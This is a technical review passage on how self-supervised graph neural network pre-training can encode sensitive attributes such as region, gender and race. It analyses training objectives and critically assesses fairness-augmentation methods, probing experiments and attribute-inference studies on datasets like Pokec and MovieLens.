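Suppose that the two groups are equally large, and that 90% of linked pairs share a group but only 50% of random pairs do. Out of 100 linked and 100 random pairs, 140 share a group, and 90 of those (64%) are linked. Of the 60 mixed pairs, only 10 (17%) are linked. A model that knows nothing can do no better than answer 50% every time, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). A model that knows only whether a pair shares a group can answer 64% or 17%, and its loss is

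$$0.7 \times 0.652 + 0.3 \times 0.451 \approx 0.591$$

Group membership alone reduces the loss by 15%. Without homophily, linked pairs would share a group 50% of the time, both answers would be 50%, and group membership would not reduce the loss.

The same calculation works for real graphs, using the shares of same-group links given earlier.

| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Linked pairs in one group | Random pairs in one group | Saving (nats) |
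|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Region | 97% | 54% | 0.144 |
| German (higher count) | Gender | 80% | 57% | 0.031 |
| Credit (sparser version) | Age | 89% | 84% | 0.003 |
| Bail | Race | 54% | 50% | 0.001 |

Region is a valuable clue to who is friends with whom in Pokec-z, while race is almost worthless in the bail graph.

An encoder can exploit the clue by setting one coordinate to +0.92 for every northerner and −0.92 for every southerner. The inner product is then 0.85 for two people from the same region and −0.85 for two people from different regions. These scores correspond to probabilities of 70% and 30%, and they lower the loss in the worked example to 0.611. The loss cannot reach 0.591 because inner products can't produce the scores required, which are negative on average across random pairs. The groups' mean vectors now differ by 1.84 in that coordinate, so the objective has created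 a sensitive direction.

Real graphs also contain better predictors of links than group membership. Two people with many friends in common are probably friends, whatever their region, so once the encoder uses common friends, region may add much less than the table suggests. But these better predictors often reveal the group too. If friendships in Pokec mostly follow towns, an encoder that represents people by town also encodes their region, because each town lies in one region.

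In *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Kose and Shen (2022) trained a GCN to predict links in citation networks, using descriptions of the articles as inputs and treating each article's subject category as the sensitive attribute. In Cora, where 81% of links join articles in the same category, the model predicted links for same-category pairs more often than for mixed pairs, with a gap of 57 points. Deleting more same-category links than mixed links during training cut the gap to 49 points and lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 80.4%.

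They also tested link prediction on Facebook friendships at two Californian universities, where 52% and 55% of links join people of the same gender. The gap there stayed below one point, although gender was one of the seven input features. This contrast fits the calculation, but the comparison isn't clean because the Facebook encoders were pre-trained with a contrastive objective and predicted links much less accurately (an AUC of about 70, against 91 on Cora), which leaves less room for a gap.

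### Filling in hidden features

Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the model to restore it. In attribute masking, the encoder receives a graph with some features missing, and a small predictor has to recover them from the vectors. For categories, such as a favourite sport, the loss is again a cross-entropy. GraphMAE, a masked autoencoder for graphs, erases the whole profile of each person in a random set $M$ and encodes what is left. It then erases those people's vectors as well, so that the decoder must rebuild their profiles from the vectors around them. The loss compares the true profile $x_u$ with the rebuilt one $\hat{x}_u$ by the angle between them:

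$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M}\big(1-\cos(x_u,\hat{x}_u)\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

An exponent above 1 reduces the weight of profiles that the model already rebuilds well.

The averaging model from the previous section, with group means of $\pm\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group, shows why the group helps prediction. If training erases Ana's value, her friends' values help predict it only because they indicate which group she is in. If she is a northerner with probability $p$, the best guess under squared error is $(2p-1)\mu$, so an encoder that predicts as well as possible has in effect estimated her group. Knowing the group with certainty reduces the expected squared error from $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ to $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, the error falls by less than 4% for a weak proxy with $\mu = 0.2$ and by half for a strong one with $\mu = 1$.

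Unlike link prediction, masked reconstruction can reward a model for encoding the group even when links don't depend on it. This happens when only some of a person's features are hidden, because the visible ones still reveal the group. With ten proxies as weak as $\mu = 0.2$ and one of them hidden, the other nine are enough to identify the group correctly 73% of the time, without any data from friends.

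Whether the sensitive attribute is itself an input also matters more here than elsewhere. If region is a column in the profile, it becomes one of the features the encoder is trained to predict. When 95% of friendships stay within a region, predicting that a user with 16 friends is from the same region as most of them is almost always right.

### Matching altered copies of the graph

Contrastive objectives compare different versions of the same graph. Veličković, Fedus and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Graph Infomax*, compared a real graph with a scrambled one. Their method, DGI, keeps every link but shuffles the profiles among the nodes, so each profile ends up among strangers. The encoder produces a vector $h_u$ for each node in the real graph and $\tilde{h}_u$ in the scrambled one. A summary vector $q$ is the average of the real vectors, passed through the function $\mathrm{sig}$. A discriminator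 $D(h,q) = \mathrm{sig}(h^\top W q)$, with a trainable matrix $W$, then estimates the probability that a vector is real:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\Big[\log D(h_u,q)+\log\big(1-D(\tilde{h}_u,q)\big)\Big]$$

Shuffling destroys the resemblance between friends, so any trait that friends share helps to detect the shuffling. Suppose each person has ten weak proxies for the group and 16 friends, and 90% of links stay within the group. We can add up each person's ten values and average these sums over their friends. In the real graph, the averages have a standard deviation of about 1.8, because some neighbourhoods are strongly northern and others strongly southern. In the shuffled graph, the standard deviation is only 0.9, because every neighbourhood is a random mix. An encoder can therefore lower the loss with one coordinate that is large in northern neighbourhoods and another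 that is large in southern ones. If only half the links stayed within the group, shuffling would not change the standard deviation, and the group would not help to detect it.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, the vectors that best separate real graphs from scrambled ones contain as much information as possible about the features in a node's neighbourhood. Such vectors would retain every proxy for the sensitive attribute. One assumption is that the entire graph can be recovered from its summary, which is generally impossible when the summary is an average of vectors. The theorem therefore indicates what the loss encourages but does not guarantee that trained vectors will have this property.

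The DGI experiments show that the training objective is not the only source of the signal in an encoder's output. On Cora, a simple classifier identified an article's topic 47.9% of the time from the raw features, 69.3% from the output of an encoder with random weights, and 82.3% after DGI training. On a network of Reddit posts, the corresponding scores were 0.585, 0.933 and 0.940, so most of the improvement came from message passing before any training. These labels were topics and communities rather than sensitive attributes, but the same could easily be true of region in Pokec. Showing that an objective adds group signal would require comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one.

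Most later contrastive methods make two altered copies of a graph and train the encoder to recognise what they have in common. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents GraphCL, which matches whole graphs, such as molecules or small collaboration networks. It drops nodes, adds or drops links, masks features, or cuts out a part of the graph, changing 20% by default.

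For a single network of people, the usual choice is a version that matches nodes, called GRACE. Let $h_u$ be a person's vector in one copy and $h'_u$ in the other. The loss for that person is

$$\ell(u) = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_u,h'_u)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_u,h'_u)/\tau}+\sum_{v\neq u}\big(e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_u,h'_v)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_u,h_v)/\tau}\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors after a small trainable network transforms them, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the person's two vectors resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. GraphCL's loss has nearly the same form but compares whole graphs instead of people.

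The encoder has to match two copies of the same person among thousands of candidates, and knowing the person's group rules out about half of them. In a network of 6,185 people, blind guessing gives a loss of about 9.4. If both copies reveal the group, an encoder that represents only the group can lower this loss by about 0.69. Any stable difference between people would also lower it, and age or taste in music may be more useful. But an encoder that recognises people from their profiles and friends will tend to represent the group as well, because people in the same group have similar profiles and friends.

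How much group information the two altered copies of the graph retain depends on how they were altered. *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (2021) defines the two most common alterations. Edge dropping removes each link with a fixed probability, and feature masking sets randomly chosen feature columns to zero for every node. Both are applied without regard to group, so edge dropping leaves the expected share of same-group links unchanged, and masking leaves the remaining columns intact.

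In the running example, ten proxies averaged over 16 friends identify the group 98% of the time. Dropping 20% of links and masking 20% of columns leaves eight proxies and about 13 friends, which still identify the group about 95% of the time. Dropping half the links and masking half the columns lowers this to 84%. You et al. justify such alterations on the grounds that a graph keeps its meaning without some of its parts, and the group signal survives for the same reason.

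Subtler alterations have much the same limitation. *Augmentation-Free Graph Contrastive Learning with Performance Guarantee* (2022) lists diffusion among the common ones. Diffusion replaces a person's links with weighted connections to everyone a random walk from that person is likely to reach. If 90% of everyone's links stay within their group and the walk restarts with probability 0.2 at each step, about 78% of the new weight still stays within the group. GCA, the method in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation* (2020), protects links between central people and mostly drops less important ones. This changes which links survive, but gives no reason to expect a more even mix of groups.

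BGRL does without the comparison between different people. Yang and colleagues describe it as two encoders, called online and target, that each process one altered copy. A predictor $f$ tries to turn the online vector into the target vector for the same person, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(h_u),h'_u\big)$$

while the target encoder's weights slowly follow those of the online encoder. BGRL and GRACE use the same kinds of random alteration, according to *Features Based Adaptive Augmentation for Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022), so the group survives equally well in both, and a trait that survives is easy to predict. Yet this loss contains no reward for telling people apart. If both encoders gave everyone the same vector, the loss would be perfect. What stops this from happening is the way the two encoders train, so the argument that BGRL must keep the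 group is weaker than for GRACE. The question is still current, since BGRL and GraphMAE are the two self-supervised methods in the benchmark of Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*.

### Alterations that target the group

If contrastive encoders keep the group because random alterations spare it, then alterations that damage it should lead to fairer predictions. Kose and Shen tried this in two papers. The later one, from 2022, also analyses what ties representations to the sensitive attribute when an encoder averages over a person and their neighbours. Let $\rho$ be the list of correlations between the attribute and each coordinate after averaging. Kose and Shen show that

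$$\lVert\rho\rVert_1 \le \lVert c\rVert_1\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_1\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)+2N\Delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' means before averaging, $\Delta$ is the furthest that anyone lies from their group's mean in any coordinate, $N$ is the number of people, and $c$ adjusts for the spread of each coordinate. The two remaining terms describe the links:

$$\gamma_1 = |1-\pi_0-\pi_1|, \qquad \gamma_2 = |1-2\min(\chi_0,\chi_1)|$$

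Here $\pi_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ with at least one friend in the other group, and $\chi_g$ is the average share of cross-group links among people in group $g$.

The proof has two steps. First, a two-valued attribute's correlation with a coordinate is proportional to the gap between the groups' means in that coordinate. Second, averaging multiplies this gap by $1-\chi_0-\chi_1$, give or take $2\Delta$. This factor is the same as $r_0+r_1-1$ in the averaging derivation, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ bound its size.

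The analysis identifies sensible targets, features that differ between groups and links that stay within them, but its bound is nearly useless. The term $2N\Delta$ grows with the number of people, so with thousands of users the right-hand side exceeds the largest possible total correlation unless people in the same group are almost identical. $\gamma_1$ depends only on whether each person has any friend in the other group. The San Diego Facebook network has almost no gender homophily, but because over 95% of people in it have a friend of the other gender, $\gamma_1 = 0.91$, close to the worst possible value. The theorem also applies to any encoder that averages, whatever its training objective, so it can't show that label-free training causes the bias.

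In *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning*, Köse and Shen (2021) replaced GRACE's random alterations with ones that use each user's region. They used subsets of 7,659 users from Pokec-z and 6,185 from Pokec-n, where 96% of links join users in the same region. They pre-trained a two-layer GCN, froze it, and trained a logistic regression on 90% of the same users to predict working field. They do not say whether region was among the 59 input features.

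One alteration masks features more often if they correlate with region. The rest delete links, and nearly all of them favour deleting links within a region. A basic version tries to equalise the numbers of same-region and cross-region links, and another concentrates on links that close a triangle of users from one region. A third makes two copies, one that loses mostly same-region links and one that loses mostly cross-region links, so that matching a user across the copies should depend less on where their friends live. A degree-aware rule avoids deleting the links of users who have few links. The table gives accuracy, the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, all in percentage points.

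| Alteration | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| Random (GRACE) | 66.0 / 5.4 / 4.8 | 66.2 / 6.5 / 8.2 |
| Masking only | 63.6 / 3.4 / 3.8 | 64.3 / 2.3 / 3.9 |
| Basic link deletion | 65.4 / 2.8 / 3.2 | 66.2 / 5.7 / 7.4 |
| Contrasting copies | 65.9 / 3.0 / 3.0 | 66.0 / 6.0 / 7.0 |
| Triangle deletion | 65.7 / 2.5 / 3.2 | 66.0 / 4.3 / 6.4 |
| Masking and triangle deletion | 66.1 / 2.9 / 2.7 | 66.0 / 3.5 / 4.9 |
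| Masking and degree-aware deletion | 65.9 / 2.5 / 2.2 | 66.4 / 4.4 / 6.1 |

As the explanation predicts, all eleven variants in the paper had smaller gaps than GRACE by both measures on both graphs. Combining masking with link deletion barely reduced accuracy.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Each Pokec-n test set contains about 620 users, so the parity gap in a single split has a standard error of around 4 points, and the results average only three splits. A grid search chose the settings, and the paper describes no validation set separate from the test users. The eleven variants also share one baseline, GRACE, so if its gaps were high by chance, all the comparisons would look favourable.

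The link alterations were fairly mild. Equalising the numbers of same-region and cross-region links would have meant deleting about 96% of same-region links, so Köse and Shen capped deletions at 85% on Pokec-z and 90% on Pokec-n. By their counts, about 81% and 72% of the links remaining in the basic version would still join users from the same region. Masking was more drastic because the probability of keeping a feature is proportional to the p-value of its correlation with region. With 6,185 users, even a correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.02, so masking removes almost every feature that is even weakly correlated with region. This probably explains why masking alone lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

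Comparing DeepWalk with GRACE supports the idea that links are a source of bias. DeepWalk learns from random walks along the links and uses no features. Its parity gaps were 12.9 and 18.9 points, two to three times those of GRACE, and its accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower. But the two methods differ in their inputs, objectives and architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

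In the 2022 paper, Kose and Shen combined four alterations under the name FairAug. Besides milder masking and link deletion, FairAug adds links between users from different regions and trains on a sample of users. Kose and Shen included everyone who has a friend in the other region and aimed for an equal number of users who don't. Only 15% of users in Pokec-n have such a friend, so the sampling changes the training graph substantially. They again used the same users for pre-training and the task, and again did not report whether region was an input.

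| Method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 67.1 / 6.2 / 6.2 | 67.9 / 8.9 / 10.1 |
| GCA | 66.9 / 7.4 / 7.5 | 67.0 / 5.3 / 7.8 |
| FairAug | 67.0 / 3.3 / 3.0 | 67.9 / 4.8 / 6.5 |
| FairAug without sampling | 67.0 / 6.1 / 6.8 | 66.3 / 6.3 / 9.2 |
| FairAug without link deletion | 67.4 / 2.7 / 4.3 | 67.6 / 3.4 / 5.1 |

FairAug roughly halved the gaps at nearly the same accuracy. On Pokec-z, leaving out sampling returned the gaps to about GRACE's level. Leaving out link deletion reduced the parity gap on both graphs. Kose and Shen argue that sampling already removes many same-region links, and that deleting more of them distorts the graph.

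Some of these numbers differ between the two papers. GRACE's parity gap on Pokec-n was 6.5 points in the first paper and 8.9 in the second, which used the same number of users but 40% more links. GCA was slightly less fair than GRACE on Pokec-n in the first paper and clearly fairer in the second. DGI's results match to two decimal places despite the different links, so it was probably not run again.

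The evidence is therefore fairly convincing about the direction of the effect, but not about its size. Neither paper trained a probe to predict region from the representations, so the smaller gaps could mean either that the group signal was weaker or that the classifier relied less on an equally strong signal.

### Other changes to pre-training

NIFTY, the framework that flips the sensitive attribute, can also run without labels. In the 2021 comparison, its parity gap was 4.5 points on both Pokec graphs, smaller than GRACE's but larger than those of the best new alterations. Flipping the attribute does not change a person's proxies or friends.

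Later methods try to alter the proxies as well. *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) first trains a generator on small subgraphs, each centred on one person. It then flips the attribute of the central person or of those nearby and rebuilds the subgraph to match. This comes closer to showing how someone's profile and friendships would have looked if they had belonged to the other group. The result depends on the causal assumption that the sensitive attribute influences features and links, but nothing influences the attribute. That is more plausible for race than for region, because people can move to be near friends or work.

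Graphair learns how to alter the graph instead of following fixed rules. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) explains that an adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the altered graph, while the encoder and the component that alters the graph are trained to make it fail. A contrastive loss keeps each person's representation in the altered graph close to the one in the original. The adversarial and contrastive objectives conflict wherever group membership helps to match the two versions, so the result depends on how they are weighted.

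The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) describes methods that separate the sensitive part of a representation from the rest instead of erasing it. One method, FDGNN, generates some examples that share sensitive values but have different links, and others that share links but have different sensitive values. The model can learn which part of a representation reflects the attribute by contrasting the two kinds.

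The most radical approach replaces the graph before pre-training. In *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026), a model called FairGDiff generates less biased synthetic graphs without using task labels, and a contrastive encoder then trains on them. On NBA, German and both Pokec graphs, FairGDiff balanced accuracy and fairness better than competing generators, especially for link prediction. This result is as much evidence about the generated links as about the training objective.

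Most of these methods need to know the sensitive attribute before pre-training. Zhang and colleagues object that different tasks may involve different sensitive attributes, so a developer would have to maintain a separate encoder for each.

### How training on labels compares

The calculation used for link prediction also applies to a supervised classifier. If two groups are equally large and the label is positive for 60% of one and 40% of the other, knowing the group lowers the classifier's cross-entropy by 0.020 nats. If both rates are 50%, the reduction is zero. In the dataset of basketball and baseball players, where the rates are about 92% and 7%, the reduction would be about 0.43 nats with groups of equal size, three times the reduction from knowing region when predicting links in Pokec-z. Supervised training can therefore reward an encoder either more or less than label-free training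 does for representing the group.

A saving of zero means that encoding the group does not help predict the label, but the training objective does not penalize encoding it either. A supervised encoder starts with random weights, and the encoder in DGI's baseline passed on a great deal of information in that state. Some features may also predict the label and reveal the group. If football posts predict someone's job equally well in both regions, the classifier will use them and pick up some information about region as well.

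With labels, training can discard information that isn't needed to predict them. Without labels, it can't distinguish useless traits from those a later task will need. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) proposes GRAFair, which trains a representation to contain as little information about the graph as possible while keeping what helps predict the label beyond what the sensitive attribute already provides. Its ablation experiments suggest that this compression also removes some sensitive information. But if the label correlates with the group, compressing the representation while keeping what predicts the label would preserve group information, so GRAFair's objective also accounts for the sensitive attribute.

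In theory, pre-training on Pokec-z probably carries a greater risk of bias than supervised training. Region provides 0.144 nats of information about links. It would provide as much about the label only if the label were positive for about 76% of users in one region and 24% in the other. A perfect classifier would then have a parity gap of 52 points, whereas the supervised GCN that Qian and colleagues trained on Pokec-z had a gap of 4.8. In the bail graph, race provides only about 0.001 nats of information about links, so even a small difference in labels between the groups would make supervised training the greater risk. Theory alone therefore does not show which kind of training produces the fairer model.

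## Evidence that representations encode sensitive attributes

Pre-training objectives can reward an encoder for representing group membership, but whether trained encoders do so has to be tested. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as region, from the encoder's frozen representations. If the probe can predict the attribute, the representations contain information about it. Most of the experiments below lack the comparisons needed to show whether that information came from pre-training.

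### What a probe can show

To run a probe, a researcher freezes the encoder, computes everyone's vector and fits a classifier, such as a logistic regression, on people whose group is known. The probe's score is its accuracy on people it has not seen. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an audit of audio models, expresses what such a test tries to measure as

$$I(h;s) = H(s) - H(s\mid h)$$

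Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before the vector is known, and $H(s\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. On average, a probe's cross-entropy on new people can't be lower than $H(s\mid h)$, so subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(s)$ gives a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the attribute.

A high probe score shows that the information is present, but a low score may only mean that the probe was too weak. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a linear probe could not identify patients' race from the vectors of some of the models, which were trained on paired images and text, but a small neural network could. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of language models, also warns that results depend on the probe's capacity.

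A good score also needs a baseline. In the Credit dataset, 91% of clients are in the larger age group, so a probe that always guesses that group is right 91% of the time without looking at the vectors. Researchers can report this majority-class rate next to the probe's accuracy. Alternatively, they can report balanced accuracy, as the audio audit does for gender, which averages the accuracy within each group:

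$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\hat{s}=0\mid s=0)+P(\hat{s}=1\mid s=1)\big]$$

Always guessing the larger group then scores 50%.

Beating the majority-class rate shows that the vectors contain group information, but not that pre-training contributed to it. The score can also rise because of proxies and friendships, as in the earlier example of ten weak proxies and 16 friends, 90% of them from the person's own group.

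| Probe's input | Accuracy | What a higher score from the pre-trained encoder would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority-class rate) | 50% | The vectors contain group information |
| The person's raw features | 74% | The vectors reveal more than the person's own profile |
| An untrained encoder's output | Up to 98% | Training made the group easier to read |

The last row is an upper estimate, because plain averaging over friends reaches 98% and an encoder with random weights may preserve most of that accuracy. A pre-trained encoder that also scored 98% would look impressive next to the first two rows, but its training might have added nothing. Veličković and colleagues' experiment suggests that this concern is realistic, because message passing with random weights made topics much easier to identify.

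An encoder can only draw on information about a group that is already in the graph. Pre-training can change how much of that information reaches the vector and how easily a probe can recover it. If the sensitive column is itself an input, the probe may just be recovering that column. *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) reports that Pokec profiles include gender and age. A probe for either attribute would be informative about proxies only if the researcher removed that attribute's column before pre-training.

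### Gender, age and occupation from film ratings

The best early evidence comes from *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019); "embedding" is an older name for a representation. The paper used MovieLens, a graph that links 6,040 users to films through about a million ratings, to train a model to predict how a user would rate a film. The model learned a vector of 30 numbers for each user directly instead of computing it by message passing. Gender, age and occupation were not inputs, and the probe used the same users and graph as the training.

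The probe was a neural network trained on 90% of the users and tested on the rest. The score for gender is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The score for age group and occupation is micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each user has one true class and receives one guess. The last two columns give the scores after training against an adversary, either for that attribute alone or for all three together.

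| Attribute | Most common class | No adversary | Adversary for this attribute | Adversaries for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC) | 0.500 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Age (F1) | 0.367 | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Occupation (F1) | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 |

The vectors clearly contained information about gender. For age, the score of 0.412 was 4.5 points above the 0.367 that comes from always naming the most common age group. Comparing it with random guessing, which would score only 0.141, would overstate the leak. With about 600 test users, the 4.5-point difference is a little over two standard errors. The 2-point difference for occupation is well within what chance could produce.

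This experiment shows more clearly than probes of graph neural networks that the gender signal entered the vectors during training. Each user's vector starts as random numbers, so an untrained model would score no better than chance. But Bose and Hamilton did not probe the raw ratings, so we don't know whether gender was easier to predict from the vectors than from a list of the films each user rated.

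### Filtering the signal out

Bose and Hamilton's aim was to remove these signals. For each sensitive attribute *k*, they trained a filter $f_k$, a small network that takes a user's vector and returns another of the same size. A user might want the system to ignore their gender, or both their gender and their age, so the filters can be combined. For a chosen set of attributes $S$, the output is the average of the relevant filters:

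$$C(u,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k(h_u)$$

A discriminator $D_k$ tries to predict attribute *k* from this output. Simplified slightly, the loss for each link is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}+\lambda\sum_{k\in S}\log D_k\big(C(u,S),\,a_u^k\big)$$

where $D_k$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the user's true value $a_u^k$. The encoder and filters train to lower the loss and the discriminators to raise it, so the vectors have to predict ratings without revealing the attributes. Each training step picks a random set $S$, which teaches the filters to work in combination. The weight $\lambda$ was 1,000, and the discriminators took five steps for every step of the main model.

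After training, Bose and Hamilton froze the filters and trained a new probe, which is a fairer test than reusing the discriminator the filters were trained against. The new probe could hardly identify gender. On age it scored 0.313, worse than always giving the most common answer. Any adequately trained probe could have learned to give that answer, so this one had probably overfitted, and its failure is weak evidence that the age information was gone.

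The adversaries may also have done broader damage to the vectors. Training against only an occupation adversary reduced the gender AUC from 0.712 to 0.551, although there was hardly any occupation signal to remove. Bose and Hamilton attribute such effects to correlations between the attributes, but a heavily weighted adversary might instead destroy much of whatever the vectors contain. With all three adversaries, the typical error in predicted ratings (the root mean squared error) rose from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton describe the increase in error as roughly 10%, but by these figures it is 17%.

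On Freebase, a graph of facts about 14,940 entities, the sensitive attributes were labels such as "award nominee". A probe identified them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 before filtering and 0.77 to 0.81 after. Filtering also worsened the average rank of the correct answer in the model's main task from 285 to 542. Entity types are closely related to which facts hold, so the filters could not remove information about types without also harming information about facts. As before, the labels were not inputs, and the probe used the training graph.

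In the third dataset, Reddit, which had about 367,000 users, the sensitive attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. Those comments were links in the graph, so this case resembles one where the sensitive attribute is an input. The filters made these links nearly impossible to predict. They worked almost as well on new combinations of attributes, where the AUC was only 0.025 higher than on those seen in training.

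In theory, if the networks are powerful enough, the information about the attribute goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. But the model could also achieve this by giving every user the same vector. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) similarly criticizes adversarial training in general, arguing that fooling a discriminator is necessary for unbiased representations but that random vectors would fool it too.

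### Friend recommendations

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma et al., 2019) looked for bias in node2vec, which learns a vector for each person from random walks along the links between people. The study used Instagram networks of 82,607 users in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London. Software estimated each user's gender and race from their profile picture, but node2vec was not given these estimates. A classifier then used the vectors to recommend new friends from the same network.

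Rahman and colleagues found that each group's share of the recommendations closely matched its share of existing friendships, and concluded that node2vec reproduces the gap between majority and minority. The next table converts their bias scores into average shares per user and adds each group's share of all users. The racial categories are the software's.

| Group | Share of users | Share of friends | Share of node2vec's recommendations | Share with Fairwalk |
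|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Caucasian | 72.2% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Los Angeles, African | 21.9% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Los Angeles, Asian | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| London, Caucasian | 80.7% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 75.0% |
| London, African | 15.9% | 15.0% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| London, Asian | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

For every racial group, node2vec's figure is within 0.3 points of the group's share of users. Recommending people at random would produce almost the same shares, so these averages do not show that the vectors contain any information about race.

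Rahman and colleagues' second, more informative measure compared the rates at which the system recommended different kinds of pairs, such as two women or a woman and a man. These rates would be about equal if recommendations were random, but with node2vec they differed. The vectors therefore probably reflected group membership to some extent, although differences in how many friends people have could also have contributed to the unequal rates. They did not train a probe to check whether the vectors encoded group membership.

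Strong group signals would be surprising in these networks because people link to others in their own group only slightly more often than chance. In Los Angeles, 65% of links join people of the same race, compared with 57% if links were random, and 57% join people of the same gender, compared with 53%. The tendency to link within the same region is far stronger in Pokec.

Fairwalk, their alternative to node2vec, changes the random walks. At each step, it picks a group at random from those represented among the person's friends, then picks a friend from that group. In the social network from the background section, Cora has two northern friends and one southern friend. An ordinary walk moves from Cora to her southern friend a third of the time, while Fairwalk does so half the time. Fairwalk changes nothing for steps from Ana, whose friends are all northerners. This would limit its effect on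 Pokec-n, where only 15% of users in Kose and Shen's sample have a friend in the other region.

Fairwalk reduced the variance in recommendation rates between kinds of pairs by 61% to 91%, depending on the city and attribute. It also predicted actual friendships less accurately. Like the averages, though, a change in recommendations is only indirect evidence about what the vectors contain.

### Attribute-inference attacks

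Privacy researchers run probes too, but call them attribute-inference attacks. The attacker has the published vectors of everyone in a network, knows the sensitive attribute of some people, and trains a classifier to infer it for the rest. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, tested this attack on vectors from DeepWalk and node2vec, neither of which took the attributes as input.

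The attacker inferred gender (three categories) for 4,039 Facebook users and location (18 categories) for 7,624 users of the music site LastFM. The table gives the F1 scores of three kinds of classifier when the attacker knew the attributes of 30% of users.

| Data and vectors | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook gender, DeepWalk | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
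| Facebook gender, node2vec | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| LastFM location, DeepWalk | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LastFM location, node2vec | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Duddu and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence of leakage, but they do not report majority-class rates, so the gender results prove little. If 60% of the Facebook users had the same gender, always guessing that gender would give a micro-averaged F1 of 0.60, about as good as the attack.

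The location results are much more convincing. Both kinds of vectors describe the same users, so the majority-class rate can't explain why node2vec's scores are about 20 points higher. At least the node2vec vectors must reveal location. This fits the previous section, where links that closely follow an attribute make the encoder more likely to represent it. Raising the share of known users from 30% to 50% increased the neural network's location score on LastFM with DeepWalk from 0.61 to 0.69, but barely improved the gender attack.

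Researchers are still developing attacks of this kind. *Taipan* (2026) trains its attack only on auxiliary graphs and does not need to query a target model.

### Moving along the sensitive direction

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues extended this question to pre-trained graph models. They pre-trained two-layer GCNs with DGI, EdgePred and GCA on Income, Credit and the two Pokec graphs. They then probed the models on the same graphs and tested whether a single direction in the representation corresponds to the sensitive attribute.

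This is the sensitive direction, written $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}h_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}h_i$$

The idea comes from language models, where subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction that roughly represents gender. Averaging over many people is meant to cancel out individual differences, but it keeps every average difference between the groups, whether or not it is relevant to the task. If northerners post more about football than southerners, $\alpha$ will include that difference.

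Zhang and colleagues divided the node representations into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they computed $\alpha$ and trained a probe to predict the sensitive attribute. They then replaced each test vector $h_i$ with $h_i+t\alpha$, for a range of positive and negative $t$, and recorded the probe's accuracy without retraining it. Finally, they repeated the shifts, replacing $\alpha$ with random vectors of the same length at angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees to it, with 100 vectors for each angle.

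The probe was most accurate with no shift. Its accuracy fell gradually to 50% as the shift along $\alpha$ grew in either direction. Shifts along vectors that pointed further away from $\alpha$ affected accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pre-training inevitably captures sensitive information and that $\alpha$ represents it effectively.

The first conclusion is partly right. If accuracy fell to 50% on groups of equal size, it must have started higher, so the representations did contain group information. But the paper doesn't report the majority-class rate or results from probes on the raw features or an untrained encoder, so the experiment can't show that pre-training added anything to what the features and message passing already provided. The fact that accuracy was highest without a shift doesn't show this either, because a probe should work best on data similar to its training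 data.

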